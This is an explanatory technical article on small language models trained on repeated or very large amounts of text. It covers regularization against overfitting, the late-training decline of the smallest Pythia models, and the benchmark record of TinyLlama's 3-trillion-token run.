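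The fit also suggests that when text is limited, most of the extra compute should go into more passes over the data, because parameters beyond the compute-optimal size lose their value faster than repeated tokens do. The team tested this with 25 billion unique tokens. A model with 27% fewer parameters, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than the model sized by the Chinchilla rule for the same compute.

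### Where the held-out loss starts to rise

The loss predicted by the repeated-token formula can level off but never rise. When fitting the formula, Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs that got worse, reasoning that a developer can avoid the damage by stopping earlier. For models trained for 44 passes, whose held-out loss rose midway through training, the formula predicted a final loss that was much too low.

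Overfitting was clearest on the smallest dataset, 100 million tokens. A model with 146 million parameters did best after 59 passes, whether or not near-duplicates were removed from the text. By then it had processed about 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 640 that Gadre and colleagues reached on new text. The number of unique tokens per parameter, only 0.7 for this model, is a better guide to overfitting than the total processed.

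Even without repeated text, models with more than 2 billion parameters had clearly higher held-out losses than models with 200 million to 1 billion when each was trained for a single pass over 100 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that poorly chosen training settings were the cause. The larger models had more than 20 parameters per token, while the overtrained models that developers release have hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

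A rise in held-out loss can also be temporary. On 100 million tokens, the loss of several models was higher after 200 passes than after fewer, but fell again with more passes. The loss of the largest models also jumped briefly at the start of some passes and then continued to fall. The developers of Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, stopped training after a small rise in loss at the start of the fifth pass. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model would have improved with more training.

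### Why larger models overfit sooner

Larger models can store more details and store them in fewer passes. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measured how many times a model had to see each training example to memorise a given share of the text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, larger models were slower at first but needed fewer passes to memorise 90%.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies how repeated passes over a fixed 200 million tokens of web text affect held-out loss when compute is unlimited. With ordinary settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell at first and then rose as the number of passes increased. Even with the best number of passes and learning rate for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

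Kim and colleagues found that they could prevent this with weight decay much stronger than the usual setting of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, so the model keeps only patterns that the text repeatedly reinforces. It is a form of regularization, which means a method that discourages a model from fitting details. The table gives the best settings at each size and the number of tokens per parameter that they imply.

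| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes | Unique tokens per parameter | Tokens processed per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The larger models needed stronger weight decay and fewer passes. Kim and colleagues repeated the search with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and found that a model of a given size did best with more passes and weaker weight decay as the amount of unique text grew. When the ratio of parameters to unique tokens stayed the same, the best settings stayed about the same, at roughly 16 passes and a weight decay of 0.8. Overfitting therefore seems to depend mainly on that ratio.

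The best settings for one model size did not carry over to others. When the team applied the 150-million-parameter model's best weight decay to every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as model size increased. Overfitting may therefore be a sign of poorly chosen settings rather than of a model that has learned all it can from the text.

### How far regularization can go

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve with three constants to the four losses and predicted that the loss on 200 million tokens would approach 3.43 as models grew. The best loss with ordinary settings was 3.75. The predicted limit is an extrapolation from only four points, although it varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds. Even without the extrapolation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained matched what the ordinary settings would achieve with about twice as much text.

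In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on 100 million tokens. Their 257-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.88 with the standard weight decay, and 3.42 with a much higher weight decay tuned together with the learning rate and the number of passes.

Xu and colleagues then added a second method, masked-input regularization. At each step, the model also trains on a copy of the text in which a marker replaces randomly chosen input tokens. The model must predict the next token without some of the preceding words, so it can't rely as heavily on exact wording. This lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and for each of five random seeds. The loss fell by only 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest, which fits the idea that large models have more overfitting to prevent.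 They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence. Accuracy on BoolQ was 10 points higher with masking, but the model without masking scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The changes on the other benchmarks were small and mixed.

Other ways of varying the text also help. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested random changes to the input tokens, prediction in reverse order and prediction of tokens further ahead. With ordinary training, the loss reached its minimum early and then rose steadily. Combining different kinds of change lowered the minimum further.

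A plateau on repeated text can reflect the training method as well as the model's capacity. Kim and colleagues trained eight models with 300 million parameters, averaged their predictions and used the combined system to generate new text. They then trained a single new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained directly on the real text. With text generated by just one such model, the loss was about 3.43. A loss of 3.57 was therefore not the limit for a model of this size, even though the team had tuned its settings carefully.

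### A scaling formula with an overfitting term

Bryant and Liu built overfitting into a scaling formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here T is the total number of tokens processed and D is the number of unique tokens. L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token equal probability, and h measures how far the model is from the best possible loss. The three terms of h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training and overfitting. The overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks with more unique text.

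The predicted loss is the lowest loss reached during a run. The overfitting term raises it when the model is large relative to its training text. The term does not contain T, so more passes never raise the predicted loss.

Bryant and Liu's runs on TinyStories used 10,000 to 500 million unique tokens, with about 5,000 passes over the smallest collection. The table gives the three parts of h for some of these runs, calculated from the fitted constants.

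| Model | Unique tokens | Passes | Model too small | Too little training | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 344,000 parameters | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| 344,000 parameters | 500 million | 5 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 28.8 million parameters | 500 million | 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The run in the middle row is the closest to an overtrained small model. It processed about 7,300 tokens per parameter over five passes, and its size accounts for about 94% of h.

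Estimates of how strongly model size affects overfitting vary between experiments. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent γ is only 0.03, so a model 84 times larger has an overfitting term 15% higher. When Bryant and Liu refitted the formula to Muennighoff's runs on C4, γ was 0.79, so a model ten times larger had an overfitting term about six times higher. The difference may come from the simplicity of the stories or the small size of the models.

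The formula also did poorly in one of the tests most relevant to language models. When Bryant and Liu used it to predict the TinyStories runs with the most compute, its typical error was about 18% of the loss, compared with 8% for Muennighoff's formula. On the C4 runs, its error was about 6%, compared with 8% for Muennighoff's.

According to the formula, every collection has a best model size, beyond which the lowest achievable loss rises. Kim and colleagues found no such size once they tuned the weight decay. The two results are compatible because Bryant and Liu used the standard weight decay of 0.1 for every TinyStories run and say that their constants apply only to one training recipe. The overfitting term therefore measures the risk under those settings, and stronger regularization would probably shrink it.

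### Memorisation without overfitting

A model can memorise passages without its held-out loss rising, because it may memorise only a small share of the text, and storing a passage word for word does not necessarily damage what it has learned from other text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly. Models reproduced more text when they were larger, when the passage appeared more times in the training text and when the prompt was longer.

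Duplicates matter even in a single-pass run, because the model may see a widely copied page hundreds of times. It can memorise such a page early, before it has seen most of the collection. A developer may therefore need to check for memorised private or copyrighted text even after one pass.

### Repeating only the best text

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how repeating high-quality text more than the rest affects overtrained models. They sorted web text by quality and built training sets that drew different shares from each level. Each set had as many tokens as the original collection.

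Liu and colleagues compared two runs of an 850-million-parameter model. One run drew 80% of its tokens from the top 5% of the text, repeating it 16 times, and the other drew 48%, repeating it about 10 times. The models did about equally well early on, but the one with more repetition later improved more slowly and finished with a worse loss. They calculated the loss from scores on five benchmarks, so the result does not distinguish overfitting from diminishing returns.

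Some repetition was still worthwhile. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that assigns a value to text at each quality level and lowers that value as the text is repeated. They used it to choose a mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, which drew half its tokens from the top 5% of the text and so repeated that text 10 times. This model outperformed models trained on four other mixtures. The usual formulas, fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures with repetition, predicted too low a loss for larger models. A developer who extrapolates from small runs can therefore mistake the effects of repetition for early saturation.

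### Small models with trillions of tokens

Models in the studies of regularization had at most a few unique tokens per parameter, while a 1-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens available has 1,000. In Bryant and Liu's formula, with the constants for C4, the overfitting term adds about 1.3 to the lowest achievable loss of a 1-billion-parameter model with 200 million unique tokens, but only about 0.001 with 1 trillion. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the largest C4 collection had 178 billion tokens, but it is small enough that overfitting is an unlikely explanation for a plateau in such a run.

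Xu and colleagues similarly trained models on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens and found that the penalty for having less text grew with model size, contrary to the Chinchilla formula. They explain that a small enough model cannot use all the information in even the smaller collection, so extra unique text makes little difference. If this holds at larger scales, repeating trillions of tokens a few times would do a small model little harm, but new text would not lower its minimum loss much either.

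Liu and colleagues began with 15 trillion tokens of English web text and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates. A run of 11 trillion tokens on the remaining text would make three passes through it. By Muennighoff's formula, those three passes would be worth about 10.6 trillion new tokens, so the repetition itself would do little harm.

The advice on weight decay may not apply to models that have already been trained on a lot of text. Kim and colleagues also took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Stronger weight decay did not help. Repeating the text raised the average score on three mathematics tests only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while using the full 73 billion tokens with the original training settings gave 39.2%.

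None of these studies trained a model with hundreds of millions of parameters or more on trillions of tokens with repeats, so they cannot rule out problems that appear only in very long runs.

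## Why the smallest Pythia models got worse late in training

None of the controlled sweeps on new text found a point at which further training made a small model worse. The smallest models in the Pythia suite are the best-documented exception. Their loss fell for the first third to half of the run and then rose. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this late degradation, because the run ended before completing an epoch. Researchers agree that it happened but disagree about the cause. One explanation would apply to any model with a narrow output layer, and the other only to models that share something in Pythia's recipe.

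### One recipe for every size

Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI released the Pythia suite in 2023 with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and it now also includes models of 14 million and 31 million. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which is about 25 tokens per parameter for the largest model and about 21,300 for the smallest. The Pile has 334 billion tokens when counted with Pythia's tokenizer, so the models trained on the standard version never started a second pass.

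The team wanted to compare sizes, so it used the same design for all of them, including choices that suit large models better than small ones. Each batch had 1,024 sequences, four to eight times the usual number for models under a billion parameters. All the models also used parallel attention. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which usually processes the attention step's output. In parallel attention, both steps work on the same input and the layer adds their results, which makes training more efficient. Developers generally avoid this design below 6 billion parameters, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge, but the Pythia models did about as well as other open models of the same size.

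The peak learning rate was one of the few settings that varied between models. It was highest for the small ones, at 0.001 for 70 million parameters, 0.0006 for 160 million and 0.0003 for 410 million.

### When the loss turned

The public training logs are the clearest evidence of when the decline began. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, smoothed the logged training loss over a window of about 3,000 steps and found its lowest point. This was step 50,345 of 143,000 for Pythia-70M and step 76,409 for Pythia-160M, or about 106 billion and 160 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step. In the table, "width" is the number of dimensions in the output layer, and the LAMBADA columns give the accuracy that Biderman and colleagues measured at step 93,000 and at the end of training.

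| Model | Width | Tokens per parameter at the end | Tokens per parameter at the lowest loss | LAMBADA, step 93,000 | LAMBADA, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 128 | 21,300 | no public log | | |
| Pythia-31M | 256 | 9,800 | no public log | | |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4,260 | about 1,500 | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 1,850 | about 990 | 36.8% | 32.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 740 | no minimum found | 50.0% | 51.6% |
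| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 300 | not examined | 54.9% | 56.2% |

The two minima are approximate. Another reading of the same logs in the paper places the minima at steps 49,700 and 77,300, and there is only one run per size. They also occur at different ratios of tokens to parameters, so the Pythia results give no general threshold beyond which small models deteriorate.

These ratios count all the weights, including the embeddings. Pythia-14M has only 1.2 million parameters outside its embeddings and output layer, so it trained on about 250,000 tokens for each of those parameters.

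The 70M model's loss rose late in training even though its learning rate was falling, which normally lowers the loss by itself. Pythia used a cosine schedule that ended at 10% of the peak rate. The rate was about three quarters of its peak when the loss was lowest, and it fell by a factor of more than seven over the rest of the run, so the true deterioration was probably larger than the rise in the logged loss.

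Benchmark scores fell too. Pythia-160M's LAMBADA score fell 4 points, which is about four standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. The score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 76.4% to 74.1%. These comparisons start at step 93,000, which was already past both minima, so they miss part of the decline.

In the copy of the suite trained on the deduplicated Pile, the final third of the run was a second pass through the data, and the 160M model's LAMBADA score fell by 5.6 points. In the copy that never repeated its data, the score fell by 4.0 points. The repeated text might explain the 1.6-point difference, but that difference is within the noise.

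### The best checkpoint against the last

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) gave the best-known description and explanation of this decline. They measured the loss of Pythia's checkpoints on 50,000 tokens sampled from the Pile and found that it rose late in training for models of up to 410 million parameters. They then compared the best checkpoint of Pythia-160M with the final one.

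| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story), accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The change in perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.29 on LAMBADA and 0.09 on WikiText. The later checkpoint had trained on more text but did worse on every test.

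Godey and colleagues also fitted a scaling formula to the larger Pythia models and extrapolated it to the small ones. The small models' final checkpoints were on average 8% worse than the formula predicted, and their best checkpoints were about 4% worse. The 4% gap is hard to interpret because the best checkpoints had not finished their cooldown. The fit also reused three constants from the 2022 Chinchilla paper that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

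The evidence that loss rose late in training at 410 million parameters is weak. Godey and colleagues' sample was 2,000 times smaller than the held-out set that McLeish and colleagues used for Gemstones. In the training logs, the 410M model's smoothed loss was 2.175 at step 128,756 and 2.173 at the end. The LAMBADA score rose by 1.6 points for the version trained on the standard Pile and was nearly unchanged for the version trained on the deduplicated Pile. The model had not clearly got worse. Its loss had almost levelled off, so a small sample could easily show a small apparent rise.

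The late decline is hard to explain from the Pythia models in the table because width, total size and tokens per parameter all change together from one model to the next. The 410M model is wider than the 160M model, but it also trained for fewer tokens per parameter than either smaller model had at its minimum. It may have avoided getting worse because it was wide enough, or because its training ended before the decline would have started.

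### An output layer that is too narrow

Godey and colleagues trace the problem to the last step of the model. After the final layer, the model holds a list of d numbers for the current position, where d is its width. The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in Pythia. Multiplying W by the list h gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum:

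p = softmax(W × h)

A model of width 1 shows why a narrow layer limits the predictions. Each token has a single number w, each context has a single number h, and the token's score in that context is w × h. When h is positive, the tokens rank in order of w, and when h is negative, they rank in the reverse order. These are the only two rankings the model can produce, however well its earlier layers represent the context.

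A model of width d has a similar but looser limit. Its scores form a table with a row for each possible context and a column for each token. This table has rank at most d, meaning that every row can be built from at most d independent patterns. If accurate prediction needs a table of higher rank, no choice of weights will predict accurately in every context. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2018.

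To find the width at which the bottleneck starts to matter, Godey and colleagues took trained models, including several Pythia sizes and Llama-7B, and froze everything except the output layer. They replaced that layer with the product of two thinner matrices, which caps its rank at r, and trained the replacement on about 150 million tokens. Perplexity got noticeably worse when r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This threshold lies between the widths of Pythia-160M (768) and Pythia-410M (1,024).

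This experiment shrinks the output layer of a model that learned to use a wide one. A small model trains its narrow output layer together with the earlier layers, which can adapt to the limit. The result is therefore better evidence about shrinking a large model's output layer than about how a small model trains.

A second measurement asks how much rank language itself needs. Godey and colleagues counted which token follows each sequence of four tokens in three text collections, turned the counts into a table of probabilities, and calculated the smallest possible error of an approximation with rank d:

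error(d) = √(σ²_{d+1} + σ²_{d+2} + …) / √(σ²₁ + σ²₂ + …)

The σ values are the table's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and each measures the strength of one independent pattern in the table. The error falls by half with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions and becomes negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

That probably overstates the rank needed. A four-token context that occurs once in the collection gives a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and many such rows raise the rank whether or not the language requires it. Also, the bottleneck limits the rank of the scores before the softmax, and the softmax can turn a low-rank table of scores into a high-rank table of probabilities.

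Their theorem connecting the two has a similar weakness. It uses the same leftover singular values to put an upper bound on the loss that a low-rank output layer adds. This guarantees that the added loss is small when the leftover is small, but the added loss can also be small when the leftover is large. Godey and colleagues call the bound loose, and in their test on Pythia-1B the loss began to worsen only once the approximation error passed about 0.6.

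### What happened inside the output layer

The most suggestive evidence is the timing of a change in the output layer. Godey and colleagues tracked the layer's singular values through training. In the small models, the values became more and more equal, as if the layer were making full use of all its directions. Then, around the time performance dropped, the distribution changed abruptly, and one direction became much stronger than the rest. The larger models did not show this pattern.

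Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors a model produces for different contexts. It is close to 1 when the vectors all point the same way and close to 0 when they point in unrelated directions. In the final layer, just before the output layer, the similarity jumped at about the time the small models started to get worse. Only models of 160 million parameters or fewer had high similarity there at the end of training. On Wikipedia text, those models got worse quickly and never seemed to recover fully.

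The width bottleneck could explain why a small model levels off early at a high loss, but it cannot by itself explain why the loss then rises. Pythia-160M was 768 dimensions wide at both its best and last checkpoints, so a layer of that width could represent better predictions than the final model made. Something must also have pushed the weights away from a better solution they had already found. Godey and colleagues suspect that the dominant direction after the collapse reflects how common each token is, but they leave this for later work.

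The researchers limit the scope of their claim because they could observe the process only in Pythia. No other suite in the right range of sizes had enough published checkpoints. The smallest GPT-2 has high similarity in its last layer, but nobody knows whether its loss rose. Meta's OPT-125M does not have this high similarity. Biderman and colleagues list OPT-125M as equivalent to Pythia-160M in architecture and in parameters outside the embeddings, so a model with this architecture and size does not always collapse.

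### Ten runs of each size

Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of the five smallest sizes. Accuracy fell somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. The decline therefore comes from the training recipe and the model size, not from bad luck in the original small runs. Because all 50 runs used the same recipe, they cannot show which part of it is responsible.

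They also looked for damage before the output layer by training simple classifiers to identify linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people, from the models' internal representations. Most classifiers' scores leveled off by about step 10,000, except in the smaller models. Some of the deterioration may therefore be in the earlier layers, although a failing output layer would also disturb them because all the layers train together.

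The two runs with loss spikes complicate the width-based explanation. Both were 410M models, and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and largest singular value, and used these to sort the checkpoints into five stages. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, but the two with spikes skipped one stage as their singular values became more uneven. Those values then fell sharply as accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues compare this with the collapse that Godey and colleagues described.

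A 410M model's output layer is 1,024 dimensions wide, above the supposed threshold, so a similar collapse can happen in a wider model. The similarity is loose, because the statistics are averages over all the weight matrices and a sudden spike differs from a gradual rise. The unusual runs left the normal sequence long before their scores fell, but the method could not reliably predict the final score until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, so it does not yet work as an early warning.

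### Changes in the attention layers

Wang and colleagues found other late changes in parts of the model that the output-layer studies did not examine. For each weight, they compared the direction of its latest change with that of its change over the next five checkpoints. Agreement below 50% means that weights tend to reverse their latest change. In the large weight matrices of Pythia-70M, agreement was below 50% for most of training, rose to a local peak near step 77,000, after the loss had started rising, and then fell again. In Pythia-160M, agreement began a lasting rise at about step 78,000, close to the step with the lowest loss.

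Pythia-410M had the same late rise in movement from about step 85,000, but its loss did not rise. This rise in movement is therefore not by itself a sign of degradation, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it causes anything.

They also measured how many directions the updates to each layer used. After the early part of training, updates to the attention matrices in two of the deeper layers of Pythia-70M used about 1% of the available directions, while those in the shallow layers used 59% to 70%. Pythia-160M had a similar pattern in its deeper layers. This is only a correlation in one run of each size, but it suggests that the output layer alone may not fully explain why the models got worse.

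### A matched model that did not degrade

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation by training models instead of examining finished ones. Their measure of the output layer's condition is effective rank, which estimates how many of its directions a matrix really uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k × log p_k)

Here p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. A matrix with 128 equal singular values has an effective rank of 128, or 100% of its width. If one value is much larger than the others, the effective rank approaches 1. Godey and colleagues measure the distance K of the singular values from a uniform distribution. This gives the same information on a different scale, since the effective rank is e^(−K) times the width.

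For the main test, Kulkarni and colleagues built a model based on the Allen Institute's OLMo models, with the same configuration as Pythia-14M except that it used sequential rather than parallel attention. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo version, trained under the same conditions, showed neither change, although it was also 128 dimensions wide and so had an equally narrow output layer.

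They then trained the same OLMo model on only 8 billion tokens with a batch of 32 sequences. Its effective rank fell well below that of the first OLMo run, but its loss did not rise, so a low effective rank alone is not enough to make a model worse. The speed of the change might matter, since the rank fell gradually in this run and abruptly in Pythia-14M.

The wider set of 108 models supports the same conclusion. Models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss on the Pile (rank correlation −0.70), but after Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which is not statistically significant. Large batches and strong weight decay both kept the effective rank high, whether or not they lowered the loss. Models of 4 and 8 million parameters did best with weak weight decay, which lowered their effective rank. In the smallest models,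 however, low effective rank was associated with greater damage from compression.

With the settings held constant, the correlation was 0.02 for the 4M models and −0.48 for the 75M models, the only size at which it was significant. Each size had only 18 models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which kept the rank high but made the loss worse.

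All 108 output layers were between 64 and 768 dimensions wide, below the threshold of 1,000, and Kulkarni and colleagues report no late degradation in any of them. The widest ones are a weak test, because none of these runs exceeded 128 billion tokens, and Pythia-160M, which has the same width as the 75M models, was still improving at that point.

The OLMo models may also not have progressed far enough to show whether they would fail as Pythia did. Kulkarni and colleagues report losses of about 5 for their 28M models, while Pythia-70M, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, reached 2.83. Unless the two papers use different units, the OLMo models had learned much less and may not have reached the stage at which Pythia began to fail.

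Sardana and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a larger model. The loss of their 151-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, about ten times as many as the similarly sized Pythia-160M had been trained on when its loss was lowest. Together with the matched 14M model, this result makes it very unlikely that small models deteriorate as a general rule.

### What is left to suspect

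The remaining possible causes are particular to Pythia's recipe. Kulkarni and colleagues point to parallel attention, the one architectural difference in their matched pair. They also found that the largest singular value in Pythia-14M was much higher than in their own versions, and suggest that methods for capping it might prevent the problem. Both ideas are conjectures. The direct test of the first would be to give the OLMo model parallel attention and see whether its loss then rises. They leave finding the root cause to later work.

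Parallel attention cannot be the whole cause either, because every Pythia model used it and the larger ones did not degrade. It could be harmful only in combination with a small model or a very long run.

Large batches and high learning rates are less convincing explanations on their own. In the OLMo models, larger batches preserved the effective rank, so Pythia's large batch should have protected the output layer. The OLMo models also had peak learning rates of 0.005 to 0.015, at least five times Pythia-70M's, and did not get worse late in training. However, the two model families used different training recipes, and a learning rate that is safe in one may not be safe in the other.

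The number format is another possible cause. Pythia's standard configuration used fp16, a 16-bit format with a limited range. According to Wang and colleagues, Pythia-1B's loss spiked late in training, and EleutherAI trained the released model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range. No one has reported retraining the smallest models in bfloat16, so it is unknown whether fp16 contributed to their decline.

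Kulkarni and colleagues advise against treating a falling effective rank as a reason to stop a run, since some of their best models had a fairly low one. Measuring the held-out loss of cooldown forks would have revealed Pythia-70M's decline before the run was half finished.

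## TinyLlama and other open models trained on trillions of tokens

In September 2023, a small team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design began training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens. That is about 2,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 300 for the similarly sized Pythia-1B. The team publicly released checkpoints and reported faults during the run, making it one of the best-documented long runs of a small model. The records show how much besides the token count changed during training.

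### Aim and recipe

The TinyLlama README (2023) addresses the objection that such a long run contradicts the Chinchilla rule. The team cited a remark in Meta's Llama 2 paper that models trained on 2 trillion tokens showed no sign of saturation. If TinyLlama's loss did stop falling, they wrote, "we can still study the phenomenon of saturation". They gave Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M as examples of saturated models, so they used "saturation" to mean degradation late in training as well as a plateau.

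The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, a ninth of TinyLlama's planned ratio. But in the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model's distance from its loss floor depends only on the total number of training tokens. That distance is 0.066 after 2 trillion tokens and 0.057 after 3 trillion, so the formula predicts only a small gain from TinyLlama's third trillion.

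Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly web text, and the training data of the code model StarCoder, in a ratio of about 7 to 3. The two datasets together held about 950 billion tokens, so the 3-trillion-token run needed slightly more than three passes. By Muennighoff's formula for repeated text, those 3 trillion tokens are worth about 2.9 trillion new ones. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule from 0.0004 down to 0.00004.

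TinyLlama's batch size and the shape of its learning-rate schedule match Pythia's. But TinyLlama copied Llama 2's design, with sequential attention and a width of 2,048, twice the threshold that Godey and colleagues proposed for the output layer. If TinyLlama had deteriorated like the smallest Pythia models, parallel attention and a narrow output layer could not have been the cause.

### Faults found during the run

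The README mentions a minor bug in the learning-rate schedule. A data-shuffling bug was more serious. The TinyLlama team told users that it had kept about 35% of the data from loading correctly and might have repeated other data within a single pass. The team stopped the run, fixed the code and resumed from the checkpoint at 1 trillion tokens.

If the model was not trained on the missing 35% before the restart, the first trillion tokens came from only about 620 billion unique ones, each used about 1.6 times on average. The model would then have trained on the other 330 billion for the first time after the restart, so some of the improvement after 1 trillion tokens could have come from new text.

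The team also lost access to its original servers and had to rebuild the training data. TinyLlama's *Recent Progress* explains that they removed a line of code that had been adding too many end-of-sequence tokens, which mark where a document stops. Training loss and validation loss (the team's term for held-out loss) both fell noticeably afterward. The team left the surplus tokens in the validation text so that results would stay comparable.

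A third problem involved the marker that opens a text, which the README links to the large improvement between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / jzhang38/TinyLlama issues and pull requests* lists an issue in which a user had asked why the loss calculation did not ignore this marker.

### Checkpoint scores

The TinyLlama model card lists scores at seven points in the training run on seven tasks, all multiple-choice or yes-no tests. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

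| Tokens | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande | ARC Challenge | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 billion | 43.50 | 29.80 | 53.28 | 24.32 | 44.91 | 59.66 | 67.30 |
| 503 billion | 49.56 | 31.40 | 55.80 | 26.54 | 48.32 | 56.91 | 69.42 |
| 1 trillion | 52.54 | 33.40 | 55.96 | 27.82 | 52.36 | 59.54 | 69.91 |
| 1.5 trillion | 53.68 | 35.20 | 58.33 | 29.18 | 51.89 | 59.08 | 71.65 |
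| 2 trillion | 54.63 | 33.40 | 56.83 | 28.07 | 54.67 | 63.21 | 70.67 |
| 2.5 trillion | 58.96 | 34.40 | 58.72 | 31.91 | 56.78 | 63.21 | 73.07 |
| 3 trillion | 59.20 | 36.00 | 59.12 | 30.12 | 55.25 | 57.83 | 73.29 |

The next table gives the published average, the average without BoolQ, and the learning rate that the published training script sets at each point. The actual rates may have differed slightly because of the schedule bug.

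| Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Average of seven tasks | Average without BoolQ | Learning rate, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 billion | 90 | 46.11 | 43.85 | 100% |
| 503 billion | 460 | 48.28 | 46.84 | 94% |
| 1 trillion | 920 | 50.22 | 48.67 | 77% |
| 1.5 trillion | 1,400 | 51.29 | 49.99 | 55% |
| 2 trillion | 1,800 | 51.64 | 49.71 | 32% |
| 2.5 trillion | 2,300 | 53.86 | 52.31 | 16% |
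| 3 trillion | 2,700 | 52.99 | 52.16 | 10% |

The published average rose at every checkpoint until the last, when it fell by 0.87 points. The drop could look like the start of late degradation at about 2,500 tokens per parameter.

### The decline at the last checkpoint

Most of the drop comes from BoolQ. The average of the other benchmarks fell by only 0.14 points. That average had fallen by twice as much between 1.5 and 2 trillion tokens, when a 4-point rise on BoolQ offset the decline in the overall average. At the next checkpoint, the average without BoolQ rose by 2.6 points.

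The 1.79-point drop on ARC Challenge could easily be noise. The test has 1,172 questions, so at a score of about 31%, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,172), or 1.35 percentage points. Sida Wang's rule of thumb gives about the same standard error for the difference between two models on the same questions. The drop is 21 questions, or 1.3 standard errors. The drop on ARC-Easy is about 1.5 standard errors.

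TinyLlama's BoolQ score fell by 5.38 points. This is more than six standard errors (0.86 points each, at 60% accuracy on 3,270 questions), so the model's answers did change. But a model that always answered "yes" would score about 62%, and TinyLlama scored between 57% and 63% throughout the run, with no trend. The drop probably reflects a change in how often the model answered "yes", the same instability that led the Olmo 3 team to stop using BoolQ.

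The average of all seven tasks has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the published decline is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without BoolQ, the decline is about a quarter of a standard error. The scores therefore give no good evidence that TinyLlama got worse.

The benchmark results also can't show that the model was still improving. The last step added only a fifth more tokens, which should lower the loss by about 0.004 according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. On the curve that Gadre and colleagues fitted between loss and benchmark error, that corresponds to a gain of about 0.13 points. Detecting it would take more than 50 times as many test questions. HellaSwag, the largest of the tests with about 10,000 questions, rose by 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.49, which fits both a plateau and slow improvement.

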